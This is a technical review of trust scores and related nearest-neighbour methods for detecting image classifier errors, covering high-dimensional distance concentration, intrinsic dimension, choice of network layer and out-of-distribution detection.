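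The kidney cell results don't fit the idea that trust scores help most when the classifier is weak. That network was only 66% accurate, so there were plenty of mistakes to detect, as there were on CIFAR-100. A trust score can help a lot when the network has failed to learn a pattern that is clear in the data, as the perceptron probably did with digits, but not when the classes are hard to tell apart, because the neighbours are then likely to be unreliable too.

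Image size doesn't explain the failures. The kidney-cell images were among the smallest, and the trust score did well on the retina photographs, which were the largest.

Confidence was the score to beat, but it wasn't good at catching errors. Bernhardt and colleagues chose cut-offs that would send 20% of the correct predictions to a person for checking. At those cut-offs, every score they tried still missed a large share of the errors on most of the datasets.

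### Vision-language models

Many newer image classifiers have no built-in list of classes. A vision-language model such as CLIP converts an image and a set of short text descriptions into lists of numbers, measures how similar the image is to each description, and applies softmax to the similarities. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls the largest resulting probability the most commonly used estimate of confidence. The paper keeps that estimate and tries to improve how it ranks predictions by changing how the model is trained.

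*To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) has almost the same title as the 2018 paper but tests a different method, TrustVLM, which uses randomly drawn examples as prototypes to represent the classes. Its results bear on whether examples can add useful information to a model's confidence score, but they aren't evidence for the trust score itself. On average over ten datasets with CLIP, the best version raised AUROC from 82.2% to 87.0% and lowered FPR95 from 70% to 54%.

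The gains varied widely between datasets. These are four of the results with another vision-language model, SigLIP.

| Dataset | Model's accuracy | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of TrustVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 83.8% | 93.6% | 98.4% |
| Textures | 61.3% | 79.7% | 87.6% |
| Aircraft | 27.4% | 77.8% | 79.6% |
| Pets | 91.6% | 95.5% | 95.6% |

The gain was almost five points on flowers, where the model's confidence already ranked errors well, but less than two on aircraft, where the model was usually wrong and its confidence ranked errors poorly. So there is room for improvement when confidence ranks errors poorly, but examples help only if they show differences between classes that the model has missed.

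TrustVLM's prototypes add information that the vision-language model didn't use in its prediction. The model classifies images by their similarity to text, so its confidence doesn't depend on which prototypes are drawn. The trust score lacked this advantage in the CIFAR experiments, because the classifiers had already learned from the images it used as neighbours.

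## Is high dimension the reason they weaken?

High dimension is probably part of the reason, but it doesn't explain the results by itself. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière and colleagues suggest that the trust score fell behind on harder images because local distances mean less in high-dimensional spaces. They cite a theorem from database research but didn't test whether it applied to their networks. Jiang and colleagues also limit their favourable conclusion to data of low to medium dimension.

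### When all distances become similar

Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) proved the theorem in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*. They consider a fixed number of data points and a new point chosen independently of them. If the spread of the distances from the new point to the data points shrinks to zero relative to their average as coordinates are added, the farthest data point ends up hardly farther away than the nearest. This is known as distance concentration.

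In high dimension, distances between points become relatively similar because a squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term per coordinate. If the coordinates are independent and have the same distribution, the sum's average grows in proportion to *D*, the number of coordinates, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √*D*. With 100 times as many coordinates, the standard deviation is a tenth as large relative to the average.

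Beyer and colleagues simulated this with a million random points. In one dimension, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest. In ten dimensions it was roughly ten times as far, and in 20 dimensions only four times. The result was almost the same when every coordinate was correlated with every other, so the effect doesn't require independent coordinates.

Distances between points become more alike in high dimensions only if the data vary in many directions. Beyer and colleagues calculated up to 100 coordinates for each point from two random numbers, so all the points lay on a plane, and the distances behaved as they do in two dimensions.

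Tightly clustered data are another exception. If a new point falls inside a cluster, that cluster is clearly nearer than the rest. This is the ideal case for a trust score, with each class forming its own cluster. But if the point falls outside every cluster, the choice of nearest cluster can become as unstable as the choice of nearest point. Misclassified inputs are more likely than others to fall between clusters, so this exception may help least with the predictions that most need checking.

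### An example with two classes

Suppose two equally common classes are bell-shaped clouds of points, each with a variance of 1 in every direction, and their means are 4 apart. The best boundary is halfway between the means, two standard deviations from each, so the best possible error rate is 2.3%. This rate is the same in any number of dimensions because the extra coordinates add only noise.

The average squared distance between two members of the same class is 2*D*, and between members of different classes it is 2*D* + 16. The root-mean-square distance to the other class, divided by that to the same class, is therefore

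$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{16}{2D}}$$

| Coordinates (*D*) | Ratio of typical distances | Chance that a random member of the same class is closer than a random member of the other |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.24 | 93% |
| 20 | 1.18 | 80% |
| 784 | 1.005 | 57% |

The last two percentages come from a formula that Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse Revisited*, derived for large *D*.

These are typical distances, whereas a trust score uses the nearest ones. With 1,000 training points per class and 784 coordinates, a rough calculation suggests that the nearest point belongs to the right class about 70% of the time. That is better than 57%, but about 30% of correct predictions would still have a trust score below 1.

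The 784 coordinates still contain enough information to separate the classes. A classifier that averaged the 1,000 points in each class and chose the class with the nearer average would be wrong only about 2.8% of the time. It would do better because averaging cancels most of the noise in individual points, which remains in the distance to a single neighbour. Jiang and colleagues mention distance to a class average as a possible replacement for distance to the nearest neighbour.

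However, similar distances can still be informative. Vandaele and colleagues show that if the gap between the true squared distances grows more slowly than √*D*, noise eventually makes the neighbours random. If the gap grows faster than √*D*, the neighbours become more reliable, even while the distances become more alike.

Suppose the squared distance between the two class means grows as *D* to the power 0.75, instead of staying at 16. As *D* rises from 784 to 10,000 coordinates, the ratio of typical distances falls from 1.046 to 1.025, but the chance that the same-class member is closer rises from 92% to 99.7%. Error detection depends only on how the scores rank predictions, so trust scores bunched just above 1 can still work well.

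A large number of coordinates is also harmless in itself, and extra coordinates can only do harm through what they contain. For example, replacing each pixel in every image with a block of four identical pixels quadruples *D* and doubles every distance, so every trust score stays the same.

### How many ways do images vary?

The usual reply to worries about dimension is that images have a low intrinsic dimension, *d*, so the manifold theorems give error bounds that depend on *d* instead of *D*. Pope and colleagues' method gives a higher estimate of dimension when an image's neighbours are at similar distances from it. For example, if the three nearest neighbours are at distances 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10, their formula gives a local estimate of about 14. Their estimates for whole datasets include 9 to 19 for SVHN and 11 to 23 for CIFAR-100.

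The true figures could be much higher. When Pope and colleagues generated artificial dog pictures with 128 free variables, their method gave estimates of only 20 to 32, almost the same as for pictures with 64. The generator may not have used all its variables fully, but *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) also found that neighbour-based methods underestimate the true dimension by more as it increases.

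They also found that estimates of intrinsic dimension usually rise in the early layers of a neural network, even though most layers can't increase the intrinsic dimension of the data passing through them. So the estimates can't even show which of two layers has the higher dimension.

Differences in contrast between images may also distort the estimates. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) uses artificial data with 70 dimensions to test a method that combines distances and angles. When the points differed in overall amplitude, much as photographs differ in contrast, the method estimated 22.8 dimensions. Dividing out the amplitudes raised the estimate to 71.9.

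*Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) estimates intrinsic dimension with a diffusion model instead of neighbour distances. The method adds a little noise to an image many times, and each time uses the model to calculate the direction back towards realistic images. These directions are roughly perpendicular to the manifold, so subtracting the number of independent directions from *D* gives the intrinsic dimension. For artificial spheres of 10 and 50 dimensions, the method gave 11 and 51. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, a similar method gave between 66 and 120 for MNIST, depending on the digit.

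Some evidence supports low figures too. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports estimates from eight methods on images of the digit 1. Seven were between about 8 and 15, and one was 85. But the method that gave 85 also gave 26 for pictures of a sculpted face that are widely thought to vary in only three ways. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) describes networks that compress MNIST digits to between five and ten numbers and reconstruct the digits accurately.

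The methods may be measuring different things. A reconstruction can look accurate without reproducing every small irregularity in a pen stroke, while the diffusion method can count a direction along which the images barely vary. Large variations contribute most to distances, so the lower estimates may be more relevant to trust scores on datasets of ordinary size.

Even with the lower figures, bringing the nearest neighbours much closer would take a great deal of data. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. Halving the distances to the nearest neighbours would take about a million images per class if *d* is 11, and about four billion if it is 23. Collecting ten times as many images would bring the neighbours 19% closer if *d* is 11, 10% closer if it is 23, and only about 2% closer if it is 97.

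A trust score can work without very close neighbours, as long as those of the right class are closer than the others. These figures therefore show how slowly extra data helps, but not how large a dataset must be to be useful.

### Four explanations

Three main explanations other than high dimension could account for the weak results on images. A good classifier may already use the information in the distances, each class may have too few examples, or the distances may not reflect what the images show. The table lists Corbière and colleagues' 2019 results alongside the average number of training images per class and Pope and colleagues' estimates of *d*.

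| Dataset and network | Images per class | Estimated *d* | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of trust score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, perceptron | 6,000 | 7–13 | 97.1% | 97.5% | +0.4 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 6,000 | 7–13 | 98.6% | 98.2% | −0.4 |
| SVHN | 7,300 | 9–19 | 93.2% | 92.2% | −1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 11–23 | 85.7% | 84.2% | −1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 13–26 | 91.5% | 88.5% | −3.1 |

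The trust score does worse as the estimated dimension rises, which is some evidence that intrinsic dimension matters. But there are only four datasets, and they differ in many other ways. The dimension estimates are also for pixels, while the trust score probably used features from inside the networks. Distance concentration may have weakened the score, but its AUROC was at least 84% in every row, so the neighbours were far from random.

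Jiang and colleagues cut the features from 512 coordinates (128 for MNIST) to 20, but this didn't give the trust score an advantage. That is evidence against ambient dimension being the only cause. It is weaker evidence about intrinsic dimension, because 20 is within the estimated range for both CIFAR sets, and Beyer and colleagues found considerable concentration of distances in 20 dimensions.

The method of reduction also matters. Principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variation, which aren't always the ones that separate the classes. Vandaele and colleagues used it to recover the order of noisy points along a line, and it began to fail at the same threshold where neighbours become random. For CIFAR-100, 20 directions may also be too few, because it can take up to 99 directions to describe the positions of 100 class averages.

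The Digits experiment supports redundancy as the explanation, because the trust score's lead shrank as the network improved, while the dimension of the data stayed the same. Xiong and colleagues' test on letters also supports it, because the same neighbours helped logistic regression but not the better classifiers. The two MNIST networks fit this pattern too, since they classified the same images and the trust score outperformed only the weaker network's confidence.

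CIFAR-100 is harder to explain in this way. Jiang and colleagues' network made almost 3,000 mistakes on it, yet the trust score brought no real gain. Perhaps the network's features contained little further information about those mistakes. In Corbière and colleagues' 2019 tests, ConfidNet improved on confidence by only 0.7 points of AUPR-Error when it learned from a similar network's existing features, and by 1.7 points when it could also change them.

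Even so, redundancy alone doesn't explain why the trust score did worse than the model's confidence on both CIFAR datasets in Corbière and colleagues' tests, since a merely redundant score would have tied. The trust score must have discarded information that confidence kept, or added noise. Either is plausible, because the score reduces a whole layer of features to two distances.

A shortage of examples is unlikely to be the main reason trust scores weaken. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, so a shortage should have hurt the trust score more there. Instead, the trust score trailed confidence by 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 and by 3.1 on CIFAR-10. However, 5,000 images per class could still be too few for CIFAR-10.

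Trust scores may weaken because the distances don't reflect what the images mean. Moving a white vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, one pixel to the right on a black background would change 40 pixels, which is a distance of √40, or 6.3. Erasing it would change only 20 pixels, which is a distance of 4.5. The stroke is therefore closer in pixel distance to a blank image than to a slightly shifted copy of itself. This is a good reason to avoid raw pixels, but it can't explain Jiang and colleagues' results, because they measured distances in late layers of the networks. Distances between learned features could be misleading for other reasons.

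Redundancy has the most direct support, because some of the evidence for it comes from comparisons in which the dimension didn't change. But it can't explain the losses, and high intrinsic dimension is a reasonable candidate for those.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could use Pope and colleagues' artificial dog pictures to test the four explanations separately. The experimenter chooses the breed, so every picture has a known label, and the generator can produce as many pictures as needed. The experimenter can also vary the number of free variables while keeping the image size the same.

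The causes are hard to separate, mainly because changing one usually changes another. For example, adding free variables makes the task harder, so the classifier gets worse and its confidence scores may get worse too. Each comparison should therefore hold as much as possible fixed.

| Cause to test | What to change | What to keep the same | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High intrinsic dimension | Number of free variables, from 8 to 128 | Image size, examples per class, and the classifier's accuracy and AUROC of confidence, matched by adjusting its training | The trust score's own AUROC falls towards 50% |
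| Redundancy | The classifier, using copies saved at different stages of training | Images, neighbours and distances, with features from a separate network | The trust score adds less as confidence gets better at ranking errors |
| Too few examples | Number of neighbours per class, from 500 to 50,000 | The trained classifier and its features | The trust score improves steadily |
| Distances that don't reflect meaning | The distance, from pixels to the generator's own variables | The trained classifier and the neighbours | The trust score improves without extra examples |

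The test for too few examples should use only pictures that the classifier didn't train on as neighbours. Adding new pictures to the original training set would change both the number of neighbours and the share of them that the classifier had already fitted.

Each comparison needs two results, the AUROC of the trust score alone and the improvement from adding it to confidence. The two scores should be combined as percentiles, with a weight chosen on separate pictures, so that a poor combination doesn't hide a real gain. If the trust score ranks errors well alone but adds nothing to confidence, it is redundant. If it ranks them poorly alone, the problem is in the distances, and the other comparisons can show whether the dimension, the number of examples or the choice of distance is responsible.

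## Which layer's features should the distances use?

Late layers usually give better trust scores than early layers or pixels, but those scores may also repeat information already in the classifier's confidence. No layer is best for every network and every kind of mistake, so the choice has to be tested on labelled examples that the network didn't train on.

The activations at each layer of a neural network represent the input in new coordinates, with some directions stretched and others flattened. A photograph's nearest neighbour in pixels may have a similar background, while its nearest neighbour in a late layer is more likely to show the same kind of object. The two distances in the trust score and their ratio therefore change from layer to layer.

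Suppose two coordinates describe a digit. The first is its shape, from 0 for a typical four to 4 for a typical nine, and the second is its stroke thickness. The training data contain a thin four at (0,0) and a thick nine at (4,3). The classifier labels two new digits as fours, a thick but clearly shaped one at (1,3) and a thin, ambiguous one at (1.5,0). A later layer keeps the shape but divides the thickness by ten.

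| New digit | Trust score in the early layer | Trust score in the later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Thick, clear four | 0.95 | 2.87 |
| Thin, ambiguous digit | 2.60 | 1.68 |

In the early layer, the clear four looks suspicious because it is as thick as the nine. The later layer reverses the ranking, which is an improvement if thickness has nothing to do with the label. But a network can also remove a difference that matters, and then distances in the later layer can't be used to detect the resulting mistake.

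Even the logits contain something that confidence lacks, because adding 5 to every logit moves the input a long way in logit space but leaves every softmax probability unchanged. Confidence is a single number, so it discards much more. Shin and Kim point out that a transformer with 768 features in its next-to-last layer has 767 independent directions in which a tiny move leaves confidence almost exactly the same. Distances could therefore add a lot of information, but those directions don't necessarily contain any.

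### Ten layers of InceptionV3

In the May 2018 version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues computed trust scores in ten layers of InceptionV3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They sampled 20 classes, drew neighbours from 10,000 images and tested the scores on another 4,000. Before computing the scores, they reduced each layer's activations to 20 dimensions with principal component analysis.

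Deeper layers generally gave higher precision in identifying both correct and wrong predictions. Jiang and colleagues suggested that early layers detect simple features such as edges, while later layers combine them into something closer to what the image shows. They published curves without summary numbers, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

Reducing each layer's features to 20 dimensions probably favoured the deeper layers. The averages of 20 classes span at most 19 directions, so 20 dimensions can hold nearly all the class information in a late layer. An early layer of InceptionV3 can have more than 350,000 activations, and its 20 main directions of variation may mostly describe lighting and layout.

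The second is the choice of test images. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, or 1,000 for 20 classes, so at least 3,000 of the 4,000 test images probably came from ImageNet's training set. InceptionV3's late layers would separate the classes more neatly on images the network was trained on than on new photographs.

The October version reported little difference between layers, which is consistent with this experiment. It compared only the network's last layers, where a single linear step separates the logits from the layer before them. Precision could easily rise from the early layers to the late ones and then level off.

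### When a late layer repeats the classifier's judgement

Training a classifier draws examples of the same class together. When training continues after a network has stopped making mistakes on its training data, the last-layer activations of each class collapse towards the class average, until the variation within a class is negligible (*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, 2020).

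That observation concerns training examples. What it means for trust scores is an inference, but the geometry is simple. In a fully collapsed layer, all the training points of a class are in the same place, so the density filter removes nothing and the number of neighbours doesn't matter. Let *x* be the features of a new input, *μ*_p the average of the predicted class and *μ*_o the average of the nearest other class. Let *b* be the distance from *x* to *μ*_p. If the two averages are equally far from the origin, then

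$$\text{trust score} = \sqrt{1 + \frac{2\,x \cdot (\mu_p - \mu_o)}{b^2}}$$

The product in the numerator and the gap between two logits are both weighted sums of the features. They are proportional if the network's final weights point along the class averages and its final layer adds no constants. In that case, the trust score depends only on the logit gap and *b*.

For example, suppose all the training fours have collapsed to (1,0) and all the nines to (−1,0), and the logits depend only on the first coordinate. The inputs (0.5,0) and (0.5,2) get the same confidence for "four", but their trust scores are 3 and 1.21. The second input is far from both points, which pulls the ratio of its distances towards 1. So even after collapse, distances in a late layer add some information to the confidence, mostly about how unusual the input is.

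Real networks don't reach this extreme, and new images don't collapse as tightly as training images. Shin and Kim tested late features with five ImageNet classifiers and 77 sets of corrupted or unusual photographs. The trust score's average AUROC was 2.8 points below confidence for a vision transformer, 1.7 points below for ConvNeXt-B and 2.5 points below for EfficientNet-B4. Across all five networks, the trust score matched or beat confidence on AUROC in only 17 of 385 tests. It matched or beat confidence in 130 tests on excess AURC, which gives more weight to errors among the most trusted predictions.

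The worst result came from ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers. Confidence had an AUROC of 55% and the trust score had 42%, so wrong predictions tended to get higher trust scores than right ones. That could happen if misclassified photographs, like the seal among the otters, have features close to those of training photographs from the wrong class.

Swin-B, another transformer, was a partial exception. The trust score beat Swin-B's confidence by 1.1 points on photographs with simulated weather and by 0.9 points on ImageNet-A, but did worse on noise and blur. The experiment didn't measure how far any of the five networks had collapsed, so it can't show whether collapse explains the differences.

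### Layer by layer with a similar ratio

Software-testing researchers have studied the choice of layer in more detail, using a close relative of the trust score. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) wanted to find inputs that would test a network thoroughly. They measured the distance from an input to the nearest training example of the predicted class, then divided it by the distance from that example to the nearest training example of any other class. A high value means the input is surprising.

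This "distance-based surprise adequacy" is nearly the inverse of a trust score. In the worked example, with the stray removed, the input (2,0) is 1 away from the nearest A, and that A is 5 away from the nearest B, so the input's surprise is 1/5. The trust score uses the input's distance to the nearest B, which is 4, so its inverse is 1/4. The method also groups training examples by the classifier's predicted labels instead of their true labels, which ties it even more closely to the classifier's judgement.

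Kim and colleagues tested the ratio on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for separating them from ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The columns are five methods of making adversarial examples, and the rows are some of the eleven layers tested.

| Layer | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 65.0 | 62.3 | 61.6 | 73.9 | 79.1 |
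| 4th | 83.3 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 79.9 | 84.2 |
| 7th | 81.5 | 70.3 | 83.3 | 82.2 | 85.2 |
| 8th | 71.7 | 70.9 | 71.2 | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| 11th (last) | 70.4 | 70.7 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| All neurons together | 76.8 | 72.9 | 71.7 | 89.0 | 92.8 |

The first layer was the worst for every method, and the last was the best for three of the five. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) also found that the distance-based version benefits from deeper layers. But for FGSM, the last layer was 13 points worse than the fourth. For BIM-B, performance dropped by 12 points between the seventh and eighth layers and then recovered, so it would be risky to test only a few layers and assume that the rest fall in between.

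These results don't transfer directly to ordinary mistakes, because attackers choose their alterations to move an image across the classifier's boundary. Kim and colleagues also checked ordinary test images, and the classifier's accuracy fell as they included more surprising ones. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) reports that the distance-based version also predicted faults better than a density-based one.

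*A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) lists the choice of layer as a known weakness of the method. It cites an example from the original paper where changing the layer reduced AUROC from 0.99 to 0.82. Those figures match a result for the density version on MNIST. The distance ratio was much steadier on MNIST, with an AUROC of at least 0.97 in every layer.

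Their own experiment also shows that results vary between training runs. They trained the same MNIST network 100 times and used the distance ratio to detect digits with realistic corruptions, such as altered contrast. AUROC ranged from 82.8% to 84.2%, although the runs differed only in the randomness of training. When they used the density version to detect adversarial digits, AUROC ranged from 88.2% to 96.3%. If one layer beats another by one point on a single trained network, that lead may therefore disappear when the network is retrained.

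### Using several layers at once

One way to avoid choosing a layer is to treat all the network's neurons as one long list of coordinates, as in the bottom row of the table. The best single layer did better for four of the five methods, but using it requires knowing which layer that is. In the combined list, layers with many neurons contribute most to the distances, whether or not they are informative.

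*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) uses features from every layer. Its method finds the input's nearest training examples in each layer and counts how many, across all layers, have a label other than the candidate label. It then compares this total with the totals for a separate set of labelled examples, as in conformal prediction. Despite the similar name, this isn't the Deep kNN outlier detector that Shin and Kim tested.

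Suppose we find five neighbours in each of three layers for the badly written nine that the classifier labels a four. Four of the neighbours might be nines in the early layer, three in the middle layer and none in the last. All five neighbours in the last layer agree with the classifier, but across the three layers seven of the fifteen disagree. However, early layers also produce many irrelevant neighbours, so some correct predictions will have a similar number of disagreeing neighbours.

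Papernot and McDaniel report that their confidence estimates accurately identify inputs outside the model, which is a different task from ranking ordinary mistakes. Jiang and colleagues cited the method as a similar use of intermediate layers, but their experiment scored each layer separately. Whether combining layers would improve a trust score is an open question that would be easy to test.

### Features from another model

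If the classifier's own features repeat its mistakes, features from a different model might not. One candidate is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It needs no labels, so its training doesn't force examples of the same class together. But accurate reconstruction may depend on details that have nothing to do with the label.

Shin and Kim provide indirect evidence of this. They compressed a transformer's late features in several ways and measured neighbour distances in the residuals, the part of the features that the compression failed to reconstruct. One type of autoencoder reconstructed the features slightly better than principal component analysis, leaving 26.2% of the variation unexplained instead of 27.8%. But distances in its residuals ranked errors worse, with an AUROC of 72.6% against 76.6%. Two conventional autoencoders ranked errors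 about as well as principal component analysis.

Large encoders that learn from images without labels are more promising. In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) used several to judge six ImageNet classifiers. They accepted a prediction if at least *N* ImageNet training images were within a set distance of the new image in the encoder's features. They tuned *N* and the distance limit on three quarters of ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs with the same classes, and tested on the rest.

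The measure of success is the average gain in accuracy as the rule accepts fewer predictions, divided by the largest gain imaginable. A score of zero means no improvement. The table gives the results for DeiT-Base, a transformer that classified 69.6% of the held-back images correctly. At that accuracy, even a perfect ranking would score about 0.81.

| Encoder | What it learned from | Numbers per image | Gain on tuning images | Gain on held-back images |
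|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, small | ImageNet, no labels | 384 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| DINO, base | ImageNet, no labels | 768 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| DINO, base, finer patches | ImageNet, no labels | 768 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| DINOv2, small | 142 million images, no labels | 384 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| DINOv2, base | 142 million images, no labels | 768 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| MobileNet-V2 | ImageNet, with labels | 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

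The number of coordinates doesn't explain the results, since the small DINOv2 encoder beat the small DINO encoder although both produce 384 coordinates, and MobileNet-V2 did worst with the most. MobileNet-V2's 1,000 coordinates probably come from its output layer, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Its poor result fits the idea that outputs trained on labels discard useful information, but MobileNet-V2 is also a small, old network, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

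The differences between the better encoders are uncertain, because the best result varied by 0.08 across three subsets of the held-out images, more than its lead over the runner-up. Combining the encoders gave 0.36, less than the best encoder gave alone.

These figures compare encoders with each other, not with the classifier's confidence. The rule also ignores the neighbours' labels, so it measures whether an image is typical of ImageNet, not whether it resembles the predicted class. A trust score computed from the same features might do better because it would use the labels.

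Any improvement from using DINOv2's features might be due more to the encoder than to the trust score. In Shin and Kim's tests, a classifier built on DINOv2 was 83.8% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 80.4% for their ResNet-50. Someone who is able to run DINOv2 alongside a ResNet-50 should first check whether replacing the ResNet-50 would be better.

The same DINOv2 classifier also shows that learning features without labels isn't enough to make distances valuable. Shin and Kim combined its confidence with neighbour distances in its own features. AUROC improved in all 77 tests, but the average rose only from 85.2% to 85.4%. The gain was presumably small because the softmax layer was trained on the same features.

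There is less evidence for text. Text encoders often place sentences about the same subject close together, so a positive restaurant review might have a negative one as its neighbour. Xiong and colleagues applied their combination of neighbours and probabilities to 1.3 million Quora questions labelled as sincere or insincere, but to find wrong labels rather than wrong predictions. They judged all eight of the suspicious examples they printed to be mislabelled, but eight selected examples can't show how often the method is right.

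### Choosing a layer on held-out errors

Anyone with labelled examples that the classifier didn't train on can compare layers directly, but the best-scoring layer may have come out ahead only by chance. With 50 errors among 1,000 examples, an AUROC near 85% has a standard error of about three points. If ten layers were equally good and their estimates varied independently, the top-scoring layer would look about four points better than it was. In practice the layers are tested on the same examples, so their estimates rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.8 between them, the overestimate would be about two points, which is still larger than most of the gains from choosing a better layer.

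Choosing the layer on one part of the held-out data and measuring its performance on another prevents the selection from inflating the measured performance. Shin and Kim do this for the weight in their combined score. They split the validation images in half, choose the weight on one half, evaluate it on the other, and average the results over five random splits. The same procedure works for layers, but the choice is less reliable because each half contains only about 25 of the 50 errors.

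It also helps to compare only a few candidates, such as the logits, the next-to-last layer, one middle layer and one outside encoder. The images used as neighbours must be separate from the held-out images. If the classifier is retrained regularly, the comparison should cover several training runs, because the best layer may change from one run to the next.

The held-out errors used to choose a layer should resemble those the system will face. In Kim and colleagues' table, the last layer was the best for C&W examples but among the worst for FGSM. A layer chosen on clean photographs could likewise do poorly on blurred ones.

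The best features are those whose trust score gives the highest AUROC when combined with confidence. A trust score from an earlier layer or an outside encoder can rank errors less well on its own than one from a late layer, yet correct more of the mistakes in confidence's ranking. The comparison should also include confidence alone. If no layer improves on it in the half of the data kept for evaluation, the distances aren't worth computing.

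## Can a trust score recognise unfamiliar inputs?

A trust score doesn't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. It divides one distance by another, which discards how far the input is from the training data. An input far from all the training data scores close to 1, and so does a familiar input halfway between two classes. Some unfamiliar inputs get high scores because the network's features place them near a known class.

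### Far from the data

Suppose that the training points of class A are all at 0 on a line and those of class B are all at 1.

| Input | Prediction | Distance to A | Distance to B | Trust score | Distance to nearest training point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 0.4975 | A | 0.4975 | 0.5025 | 1.01 | 0.4975 |
| −100 | A | 100 | 101 | 1.01 | 100 |

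The last two inputs have the same trust score for different reasons. The third is ambiguous, and an expert could be asked to choose between A and B, but the fourth may belong to neither class.

The score approaches 1 far from the data because the two distances can't differ by much. Let *b* be the distance from the input to the nearest point of the predicted class, and *g* the distance from that point to the nearest point of any other class. Going to the other class by way of that point covers a distance of *b* + *g*, and the direct route can't be longer, so

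$$\text{trust score} \le \frac{b + g}{b} = 1 + \frac{g}{b}$$

The same argument in the other direction gives a lower limit. If an input is ten times as far from the training data as the largest such gap between classes, its score must be between 0.91 and 1.1. Theorem 4 usually gives no guarantee for scores that close to 1.

The ratio *b*/*g* is the distance-based surprise that Kim and colleagues used to compare layers. Close to the data, it is nearly the inverse of a trust score, but it keeps growing as inputs get farther away. In the table it is about 0.5 for the ambiguous input and 100 for the distant one. Chouragui and colleagues' half-difference does worse than either ratio here, because it gives the input at −100 a score of 0.5, the same as an input exactly on A's training points.

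A trust score near 1 is still a useful warning if correct predictions on familiar inputs score much higher. The classifier's confidence may give no warning. For example, a logistic regression with its boundary at 0.5 gives A a higher probability the further left an input lies, and that probability could be almost 100% at −100. But in the earlier example with 784 coordinates, the typical ratio for familiar inputs was only 1.005, so a trust score near 1 wouldn't stand out.

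### Unfamiliar inputs that score high

A digit classifier might learn to recognize a zero by its closed loop and ignore any small tail. Its features would then place a letter Q among the zeros. If the Q is 1 away from the nearest zero and 5 away from the nearest other digit, its trust score is 5, even though it isn't a digit. Absolute distance in the same features wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the Q is close to training examples.

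Shin and Kim acknowledge that their method can't detect a changed image whose features are typical of the wrong class.

### Measuring absolute distance instead

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) proposed the Deep kNN detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. Unlike a trust score, it doesn't use the training labels or the classifier's prediction. It measures the distance from an input to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among all the training examples, and flags the input as unfamiliar if that distance exceeds a cut-off, usually one that accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

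One test of Deep kNN used a CIFAR-10 network, *k* = 50 and five sets of unfamiliar images. At the 95% cut-off, Deep kNN wrongly accepted 29% of the unfamiliar images on average, compared with 58% for the network's confidence. Training the network to group images of the same class together reduced Deep kNN's rate to 11%. CIFAR-100 images, which are more like the training data, were harder to detect, and Deep kNN accepted 39% of them even with this training.

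The method first scales every feature vector to length one, which Sun and colleagues found important for good results. The detector therefore compares only the directions of the vectors. If an input's features were exactly 100 times those of a training image, the detector would treat the two as identical.

Deep kNN can separate the last two rows of the table but not the first two, because those have the same input and differ only in the prediction. Absolute distance predicts errors when the classifier fails on unfamiliar inputs, while a trust score predicts them when the input is closer to neighbours of the correct class than to those of the predicted class.

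A classifier can still be accurate on unfamiliar inputs. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained networks to recognize ten kinds of target in simulated radar images with heavy random noise added. They then used Deep kNN with a cut-off meant to flag 1% of images like the training data as unfamiliar. It flagged 48% to 92% of the same kind of simulated images without the noise, depending on the network, although the networks still classified these images accurately. It flagged only 16% to 32% of a set of real radar images, on which the networks were less accurate.

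Using both measures would distinguish all four rows of the table. A system could send inputs far from all training data to someone who can consider labels outside the classifier's list, then use the trust score to rank the rest. Li and colleagues similarly propose separate cut-offs for familiarity and for trust in the label.

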